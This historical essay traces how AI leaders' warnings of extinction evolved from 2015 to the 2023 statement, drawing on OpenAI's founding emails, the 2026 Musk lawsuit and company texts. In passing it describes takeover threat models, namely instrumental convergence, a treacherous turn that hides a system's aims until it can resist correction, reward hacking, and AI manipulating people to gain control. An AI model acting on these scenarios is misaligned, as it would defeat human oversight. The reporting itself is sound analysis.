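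Altman described the indifference that the Singularity Institute had warned of, in which a machine takes resources that people need or is safer without them. He compared this to washing one's hands, which kills bacteria without any ill will towards them. He had learned as a student that programs often find unexpected ways to meet the measure of success their designers set. He thought someone would probably tell a program to survive and reproduce, and that even if nobody did, survival would help it achieve many other goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

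One of Altman's supporting arguments is weaker. He suggested that astronomers might see no sign of other civilisations because biological intelligence always builds machines that wipe it out. But a machine that consumed its makers' resources would presumably go on to consume others, which would make it easier for astronomers to notice. Altman had to add that the machines "for some reason" then make themselves undetectable.

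In his second post, Altman called on the United States and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, and proposed a new American agency to do so. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and the agency would look for groups that were secretly training such a system or already using one. Past a certain point, developers would have to work on computers not connected to any network, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. The first superhuman system would have to do no harm to humanity and have almost no effect on the world beyond detecting rival systems. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build in that last rule, and that the safeguards would probably stop only accidental errors. He also wanted regulation to slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good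 guys", but he did not explain how an agency would distinguish between them.

The people he thanked for reading drafts included Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. He gave special thanks to Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

In June 2015, Altman, who was already planning an AI company of his own, told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that some great companies would be created first. He was plainly joking about the companies. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also reports that Altman would have had President Obama spend perhaps $100 billion on safety research, ten thousand times Musk's grant.

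### How OpenAI began

The best evidence about OpenAI's founding is a set of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. According to The Tech Emails Files, an index of the trial exhibits, he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

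In about three months, Altman had gone from asking governments to control the technology to proposing to build it first. DeepMind's founders had reasoned in much the same way. The argument assumes that nobody can stop the technology and that the new project will be safer than Google's. In the email, Altman asserts the first assumption and supports the second only with the non-profit structure.

A later email described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for individual empowerment. According to The Verge, the two men also discussed requiring a "second key" to release anything dangerous, as with weapons that need two people to launch. Musk called governance critical and said he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. In November he suggested an independent non-profit that would distribute strong AI widely.

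Musk told a jury in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In his account, the two quarrelled in 2015 after Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and Musk worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously. Tegmark, who had heard them argue at a party, told a similar story in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, so the quarrel is fairly well attested. It cannot be the whole explanation for OpenAI's founding, because Altman's emails show that he had his own reasons. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk also claimed to have met Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI.

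The emails and the testimony show two fears, that a machine might escape everyone's control, the danger in Altman's first post, and that the wrong person or company might control it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports Musk's complaint that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI, with no counterbalance. In a 2016 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. Altman testified that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no single person should control AGI, however good their intentions.

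OpenAI launched in December 2015 with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Greg Brockman and Sutskever leading the staff. It sought to address the second fear by sharing its work. Asked in a launch interview whether sharing would help a villain, Altman answered that most people are good and that many AI systems working together would contain the occasional bad actor. He thought this was much safer than having one system a billion times more powerful than any other. Nine months earlier, he had called in a blog post for advanced work to be confined to computers with no network connection.

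### The objection to openness

Within days, someone who shared the founders' fear of extinction raised a serious objection to the plan. *Should AI Be Open?*, a widely read essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines a careful developer racing a careless one. The careful developer spends years testing a system before switching it on, so the careless one will win a fair race. The careful developer's best hope is to attract the strongest researchers and stay well ahead. If that developer publishes everything, it loses its lead because the careless one can download the plans and run them, and the least cautious person in the world then sets the pace for everyone.

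The strength of this objection depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. If systems improve gradually and do what their users ask, many groups will have similar ones, and the main danger is that somebody monopolises the technology. Openness is then a sensible defence. If a system can go from modest to superhuman ability in weeks, and its developers cannot be sure of its aims, giving everyone a copy multiplies the chances of disaster. The essay conceded that a monopoly might still be dangerous, but argued that the government would break up a company that grew too powerful. An AI company could outpace a government only if progress were very fast, which is when openness would be most dangerous.

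Hassabis emailed Musk the essay at the start of January 2016, warning that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Internal Tech Emails reproduces part of the message. His tone in private was very different from that of his Royal Society speech. Hassabis ran a competitor to OpenAI, but he was not obviously arguing in DeepMind's interest, since DeepMind could also have used whatever OpenAI gave away.

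Sutskever conceded much of the point to his colleagues. He wrote that if a sudden takeoff was possible and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. OpenAI later published his conclusion that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and he considered sharing the science useful in the short term for recruiting. Musk replied "Yup," according to Fortune (2024). Less than a month after the launch, the founders had privately agreed that openness was temporary, while the public was still relying on the launch interview.

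### The break with Musk and the trial of 2026

By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations could not pay for AGI, and they discussed adding a for-profit arm. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, reports that Musk sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, though he testified that new shareholders would have diluted his holding over time. Brockman and Sutskever objected, reminding Musk that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis and telling him that OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let him become a dictator himself. Musk had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which he saw as the only path with any chance of matching Google. He left in 2018, after giving about $38 million.

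Musk sued in 2024, a year after launching his own AI company, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a charity. OpenAI replied that nobody had made such a promise and that Musk wanted to hold back a competitor. Both sides told the jury in Oakland, California, that they had wanted to develop AGI safely for the benefit of humanity, and each accused the other of seeking control.

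The jury heard little expert evidence on the danger that had brought OpenAI's founders together. Musk's lawyers had called Russell as an expert witness, and OpenAI asked the court to exclude him. In the motion, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, OpenAI called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist". Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 extinction statement. The motion is poor evidence that Altman had changed his mind, because lawyers will use whatever argument may exclude the other side's witness, but it does show that OpenAI was willing to describe the fear as alarmism when that suited its case.

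Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed in part. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she allowed Russell to testify that AI is transformative, that it carries substantial risks without more work on controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks. She excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction without adopting them as his own, and an expert may not simply pass on hearsay. She also found that, so far as the opinion relied on those estimates, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value.

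The argument resumed on 30 April, before the jury came in. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, told the judge that "we all could die because of AI", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The judge remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite these risks. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said (Ortutay, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026), adding that a federal court might one day hold such a trial. She was deciding what was relevant to a dispute about a charity, and made no finding on whether extinction is likely.

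The subject came up anyway. Before Russell testified, Musk told jurors that AI "could kill us all". Russell listed harms such as discrimination, job losses and misinformation. He also testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a large and growing advantage (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*).

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk promised to appeal and complained that nobody had ruled on the merits (Ortutay 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). Because the jury decided only whether he had sued in time, the verdict does not settle whose account of the founding is right. The emails from 2015 are better evidence than the testimony, because their writers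 had no stake in a lawsuit at the time.

### What the documents of the period named

Musk and Altman had personally spoken of the end of humanity, but the joint and institutional texts of these years were more reserved.

| Text | Harm it names | Names extinction or existential risk? | What it promises or asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico open letter, January 2015 | "Pitfalls" | Neither | More research |
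| OpenAI's launch post, December 2015 | Damage to society from AI that people build or use incorrectly | Neither | Research for everyone's benefit, with publication encouraged |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, June 2016 | Accidents | Neither, as a subject of its research | Experiments on five technical problems |
| Asilomar Principles, January 2017 | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | Existential risk | Planning in proportion to expected impact |
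| OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | Harm to humanity, an unsafe race, concentrated power | Neither | To stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI |

OpenAI came closest to a warning in its launch post when it wrote that the damage human-level AI could do to society was as hard to imagine as the benefits. Damage to society can mean anything from lost jobs to extinction. Ten months earlier, Altman had written specifically about the threat to humanity's existence.

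*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges the public discussion of superintelligent agents but examines accidents without invoking such extreme scenarios. Amodei, then at Google, wrote it with five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought people could study accidents productively this way, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of real AI systems, and used an office cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of problem. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter. It might earn its reward by covering up a mess instead of removing it. Its owner might be too busy to check its work often enough. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket. It might also carry habits learned in an office into a factory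 where they are dangerous.

Amodei had read Altman's drafts the year before, so he knew the argument that AI could cause human extinction well. The robot that hides the mess fails in the same way as the superintelligent machine in that argument, by satisfying the letter of its instructions but not their intent. Researchers could run experiments on the robot's version of the problem and publish the results, and sceptical colleagues could join in without accepting that AI might cause extinction. But a reader who knew the field only through this paper would have learned that AI might be unreliable, and would have had little reason to think that some of its authors' colleagues feared AI could kill everyone.

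The Asilomar Principles went further. They came out of the Future of Life Institute's second conference, held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and each had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants. One of the 23 says that risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Another calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve themselves recursively. The signatories included Hassabis, Sutskever of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook.

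Several developers had therefore signed a text containing the words "existential risks" more than six years before the 2023 statement. But expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a signatory who thought the probability close to zero could support the principle and do almost nothing. LeCun, who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, was among the signatories.

OpenAI's Charter, published a couple of months after Musk left the board, makes a demanding promise in mild language. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and commits the company to making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It expresses concern that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI therefore promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious"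 project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Very few companies promise to give up their main business to a rival, and the promise makes most sense if OpenAI thought that a careless AGI project could do irreparable harm. The Charter doesn't specify that harm, and it lets OpenAI judge whether a rival deserves its help and how close the rival is to AGI. OpenAI argued that in the meantime it had to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter also stated publicly what Sutskever had told Musk privately in 2016, that OpenAI expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns.

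## 2019 to May 2023: from private worry to public warning

After OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, the leaders of AI companies rarely said in public that their work could end humanity, although several of them had said so before. This changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Six months later, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement.

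### A taboo among researchers

David Krueger turned to machine learning in 2012, when Hinton's online lectures convinced him that neural networks might produce superintelligence within a few decades. He already feared that such a system could cause human extinction, and he went to Montreal to study under Bengio, hoping to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that he found nobody really thinking about the risk. For most of his time in the field, he said, it was "a taboo topic", and researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He believes this set back the public debate by years.

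Krueger's account is first-hand, but he is also a campaigner. He wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and he later initiated the 2023 extinction statement. In his opening remarks to the members of parliament, he named nobody whose career suffered. Yudkowsky, another campaigner, gave a similar account in TIME in March 2023, writing that many researchers thought they were heading for a catastrophe and that more of them dared to say so in private than in public.

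Some researchers had a very different experience. OpenAI's chief futurist recalled on the company's forum joining as an intern in mid-2017 and putting a lot of effort into how to build the technology safely over the long term. Legg led a safety team at DeepMind and regularly asked job applicants what AGI might do, which suggests that people there could discuss the subject. The taboo was probably strongest in universities and weakest in the few companies whose founders expected AGI.

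Besides fearing for their careers, researchers had reasons for silence that Krueger, in *Facing AI extinction* (April 2023), called "cultural and historical". Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment by 2012, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks, such as self-driving cars, and dismissed outsiders' worries as science fiction. Hinton similarly recalled that only a few people had believed AI could become smarter than people, and that he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more, according to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. A researcher who believed that had little reason to raise the subject.

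### Anthropic's founding

At OpenAI, one group of researchers expected very fast progress. In 2019 several of them helped develop scaling laws, formulas that predict how much better a model becomes as developers make it larger and train it on more data. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing tenfold each year. If both trends continued, anyone with enough money could build a much more capable system without a new scientific idea. The same team led the training of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

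Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind because he was afraid of AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

The founders later explained their reasons for starting the company in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They believed that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and they were not confident that it would go well. Kaplan, a co-founder, gave the US Senate nearly the same explanation in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023). Both texts were written two years after the founding, so they are weaker evidence of the founders' thinking in 2021 than OpenAI's emails are of its founders' thinking in 2015.

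Anthropic's founders argued that safety research required some of the largest models in the world, so they did not pursue it at a university. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, somebody would also need one to prove it.

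Anthropic was the third company in this history whose founders feared AI and decided to build it. DeepMind's founders thought they understood the risks better than others did, and Altman thought nobody could stop the technology. Anthropic's argument is more specific because it depends on a claim about research methods that other people can test. But the same argument could justify building every new generation of models, since each may have dangers that the last one did not. The company acknowledged that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology.

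Anthropic gave up the chance to release Claude before ChatGPT came out. It trained an early version in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and got most of the public attention. Anthropic began to deploy Claude only after the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

### ChatGPT and OpenAI's February text

ChatGPT reached a million users in as little as five days, according to Bove's *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT 'breaks capitalism'* (2023). In January 2023 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that if the technology went badly, it would be "lights-out for all of us" (quoted in Bove, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*, 2023). He acknowledged that extinction was possible but gave no odds.

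A month later he expressed a similar view in an OpenAI document, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that OpenAI would be delighted if the people in the field who considered the risks of AGI fictitious were right, but that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential." OpenAI's 2018 Charter had not mentioned existential risk. He also wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could cause "grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic government with a decisive lead in the technology could too.

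Altman thought stopping AGI development forever was neither possible nor desirable. He proposed releasing gradually stronger systems, so that people could learn from the mistakes of weak ones instead of having to get everything right in one attempt. He expected that AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and he thought independent auditors should examine new systems before release. He added that it might later be important to have an independent review before training and to limit how fast developers increased their computing power.

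Altman had sent a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond" to Nate Soares, a leading advocate of the extinction argument who ran MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. Soares published his remarks beside the draft and final wording in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, leaving out some passages at Altman's request. Readers can compare the two versions to see what changed after he read the draft.

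| Passage in the draft | Soares's comment | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will act as if the risks are existential | "hooray" | Unchanged |
| Safety and capabilities often have to advance together | Capabilities are far ahead, and at the current ratio "we die" | Adds that safety progress must increase relative to capability progress |
| Releasing weaker systems will "avoid" having only one chance to get it right | It does not help with the one-chance problems he expects | "Avoid" becomes "minimize" |
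| OpenAI would "significantly change our plans" if releases became too risky | Too vague | Specifies plans "around continuous deployment" |
| A reference to OpenAI's approach to alignment research | The approach fails unless early systems are already very well aligned | Deleted |

The most important sentence, on existential risk, was already in the draft Soares reviewed, so it cannot have come from his comments. His clearest success was the added sentence about safety progress. After he complained about vagueness, the passage about changing plans became clearer but covered only how OpenAI released its models. Altman thanked nine other people by name for reading drafts, including Holden Karnofsky, Jack Clark of Anthropic and two Microsoft executives, any of whom could have prompted some of the changes.

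Soares thought Altman had reworded the text to allow for more views of the future, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own view. Their main disagreement was about gradual release. It lets developers fix faults early if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, but it does not protect against what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction. Soares added that OpenAI's actions mattered more than its words, and that the company was probably "on track to get everyone killed".

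The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar objection in his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He imagined ExxonMobil promising, in a fine statement on climate change, to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might be grateful for the statement and still notice that the company would keep selling oil.

### Anthropic's "Core Views"

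Yudkowsky and Soares had praised OpenAI for an earlier text on its alignment plans, although they thought the plan was wrong. In *A challenge for AGI organizations*, their colleague Rob Bensinger relayed their challenge for Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans. Anthropic published "Core Views" on 8 March 2023, less than two weeks after OpenAI's later text. It gave a different reason for the timing: more people had become aware of AI's progress.

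Anthropic described the possible results of failure as "catastrophic", "dire" and "disastrous", but did not use the word extinction in its account of the risks. It wrote that people might be unable to check a system much more competent than themselves, just as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. It also feared that rapid progress would upset economies and the balance of power between countries, which would make careful development harder.

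Anthropic set out three scenarios for how hard it might be to make AI safe. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic's job would then be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. If the truth was close to the pessimistic scenario, the world might have to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

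OpenAI had used the stronger word for the danger, but Anthropic was more willing to describe circumstances in which development would have to stop. Neither company gave a probability or specified what evidence would make it stop. Anthropic wrote that it would assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It also wrote that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so a company that followed this rule strictly would find it hard to justify training those systems. Anthropic argued that it needed frontier models to learn which scenario it was in, and it planned to publish commitments not to go past certain capability levels unless it could meet safety standards.

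Matuschak, in notes titled *Anthropic*, found the text unpersuasive because it did not discuss anyone's incentives. He argued that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, and that a claim that they would resist needed a long justification. Anthropic knew the industry was under pressure, since it had warned that competition might lead companies to release untrustworthy systems, but it gave readers little reason to expect that it would resist that pressure. It launched Claude to the public on 14 March, six days after publishing the text and the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

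### The pause letter

Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. Developers could keep improving and selling the systems they already had.

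The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks whether people should develop minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. These are existential risks, but the letter does not mention extinction directly, and it gives equal prominence to propaganda and lost jobs. To support its demand for a pause, it quotes a vague remark that OpenAI's Altman had made five weeks earlier, in February, that independent reviews and limits on computing power might become important at some point. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now."

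The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Somebody shared it on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added false names to the list of signatories. Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, and the total later passed 31,000. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced that Bengio, its founder, had signed on 29 March.

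Very few company leaders signed. The exceptions included Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI; Connor Leahy, who ran a smaller laboratory called Conjecture; and Musk, who launched his own AI company later that year. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Kahn it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, and referred him to the company's earlier blog post.

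The institute believed that the laboratories privately wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. No frontier developer tested this by offering to pause if the others did. In April, Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done some of what the letter requested, but outsiders could not check, and the company did not commit to waiting.

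Some critics objected to the letter's premises. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who ran a company, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and thought only governments could enforce it, and that they would be stopping a technology they did not understand. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the letter fed the hype about AI. The institute had cited her paper as evidence of the danger, but she replied that it was about people concentrating power, reproducing oppression and damaging the environment, not about AI being too powerful.

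Nineteen current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose panel had been sceptical in 2009, also published a letter on the risks of AI, according to Document Journal's *Geoffrey Hinton has left Google, joining the chorus of industry leaders* (2023). They included Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. They called for collaboration on AI's promise and risks, a much milder request than a pause.

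### Yudkowsky's article and the White House briefing

Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for far too little. In TIME on 29 March he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that people could not make such a system safe by trial and error, as they normally do with new technologies, because nobody would survive the first serious failure. He thought making it safe could easily take thirty years, so a six-month delay would accomplish very little.

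He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the largest computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use in training, lowering the limit as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he argued, others should be willing to destroy it in an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes. Two days later he explained that he meant a conventional attack on a country that might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and that he still opposed using them first.

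The article presented the extinction argument explicitly to a large general audience. The next day Peter Doocy, a Fox News reporter, quoted its prediction at a White House briefing and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". People in the room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She answered that the government had a "comprehensive process in place" and had published a blueprint for AI rights the previous October.

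The exchange became a symbol of official complacency, and Asher (2023) put the laughter in the headline, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*. The transcript in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) gives a more favorable impression of her. The laughter followed Doocy's deadpan understatement, and when he asked whether the president was worried about AI becoming self-aware, she said the administration was taking the subject very seriously. But she did not answer the question about extinction.

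An example in Krueger's April article shows how developers could believe their own warnings and continue anyway. He asked readers to imagine a system with a 99 per cent chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1 per cent chance of escaping control and killing everyone. He wrote that many people might choose to switch it on. In a world of eight billion people, that 1 per cent chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, but the owner would get most of the benefit and carry only a tiny share of the risk.

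### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google. Hinton, who was 75, said his age was part of the reason. He also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", he wrote in a tweet quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He added that Google had acted very responsibly.

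In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton did not expect machines to become more intelligent than people before 2070. By March 2023, he thought general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less (Prakash, 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*). He told another interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and asked how humanity could survive that (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

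In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports the reasons Hinton gave two days after the news broke. Hinton had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But the latest language models seemed to hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any person, with far fewer connections than a brain has. He also said that developers can run many identical copies of a model and share what one copy learns with all the others, while a person who has learned quantum mechanics has to teach it to somebody else slowly.

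Hinton then described a version of instrumental convergence. He expected that sooner or later somebody would give these systems the ability to set their own intermediate goals, and that a system would quickly learn that more control helps with almost anything. Having learned manipulation from every novel and from Machiavelli, it could persuade people to act for it, so it would not need to operate weapons or machinery. It might keep people alive for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not." He thought it quite conceivable that humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. He did not give a probability for this at the conference.

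Besides extinction, Hinton warned of false images and text, lost jobs and people using AI to do harm, and he partly regretted his life's work. He had not signed the pause letter. He thought stopping AI might be rational but expecting it to happen was naive, given the competition between companies and between the United States and China. Even so, he said companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them.

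Hinton had left Google, so his warning did not commit the company to any position. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked him for his work and repeated that the company was taking "a responsible approach", but did not say whether he thought Hinton was right about the danger.

### Washington and Downing Street

On 4 May, five weeks after the laughter at the briefing, Vice-President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) at the White House. President Biden joined them briefly and told them that their work had enormous potential and enormous danger. The official summary of the meeting mentioned risks to individuals, society and national security, but not extinction.

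Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out the sentence from Altman's 2015 blog post about the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. The post was about machines killing everyone, but Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Blumenthal said his own greatest nightmare was mass unemployment and asked what Altman's was. Altman gave a fairly optimistic answer about jobs.

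Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear and asked him to. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." This was much weaker than what he had written in 2015 or said four months earlier. He was now under oath and speaking for a company that had raised billions of dollars from Microsoft, and the senators had shown most interest in jobs, elections and copyright. He did not retract his earlier warnings, but a senator who had not read them would not have learned that he feared extinction.

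He asked Congress to create an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. The agency would set safety standards, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check that companies met them. He also repeated that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and said it had no plans to start in the next six months. That was as long as the pause letter had asked for, but he did not promise to wait.

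On 24 May, six days before the 2023 extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at 10 Downing Street. According to the government's account, published the same day, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats".

### What prompted the warnings

New capabilities best explain why some people changed their minds. Hinton and Bengio had both thought Legg's forecasts crazy, but took the danger seriously after seeing recent language models. The company leaders had accepted much of the argument years before ChatGPT, so its release doesn't explain their beliefs, but it did give them a much larger audience. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) wrote that concern about these models had grown since ChatGPT's release, and that the people building the technology often raised the more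 hypothetical fears themselves.

Outside campaigns had more influence on the public discussion than on what the companies did. MIRI's arguments had been circulating among AI developers for two decades, but Soares's review of Altman's draft changed little of substance. Politicians and executives had to respond to the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article within days, but no frontier developer accepted the demands in either. It is hard to tell whether the letter influenced Hinton, who never signed it and told Google in March that he was leaving.

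Hinton and Bengio probably did more to weaken the taboo. Researchers had been able to dismiss Musk and Hawking as outsiders, but Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the work on neural networks that made ChatGPT possible. Neither was selling a chatbot, and Hinton had just resigned from Google. After they spoke out, a younger researcher who raised the risk of extinction had less reason to fear looking ignorant. There is no comparable evidence that they changed Altman's or Amodei's mind, since OpenAI and Anthropic had published their texts before Hinton resigned.

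The prospect of regulation affected where the companies gave their warnings and perhaps how they phrased them. Once governments were considering rules, companies had a reason to help write them, and six days after Altman's testimony, he and two colleagues published a proposal for governing superintelligence. The prospect of regulation cannot explain Legg's 2011 interview or Altman's 2015 posts, because no such rules were close then. Altman had also asked for a regulator in 2015, before he had an AI company to protect. By 2023 he ran the market leader, and a licensing system could burden smaller rivals more than OpenAI, so the same request was weaker evidence of his sincerity.

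## The one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement on its website: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Several hundred people had signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had not signed the pause letter two months earlier.

### How the statement came about

The idea came from David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament that he "initiated" the statement. In 2023 he was an assistant professor at Cambridge, and people had mocked him for years for worrying about extinction, according to an Associated Press report in The Columbian. He said scientists hesitated to speak out partly because they did not want to seem to claim that AI was conscious or "doing something magic". He thought a system could threaten humanity without being self-aware or choosing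 its own goals. He saw many ways things could go badly, and thought extinction caused by systems out of human control had historically been the most controversial to raise.

The Associated Press described a smaller role for Krueger, who it said had "helped push for the letter". A week later, the Center for AI Safety said in *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that it had written the statement. The two accounts are compatible if Krueger proposed a statement and the Center wrote and organised it.

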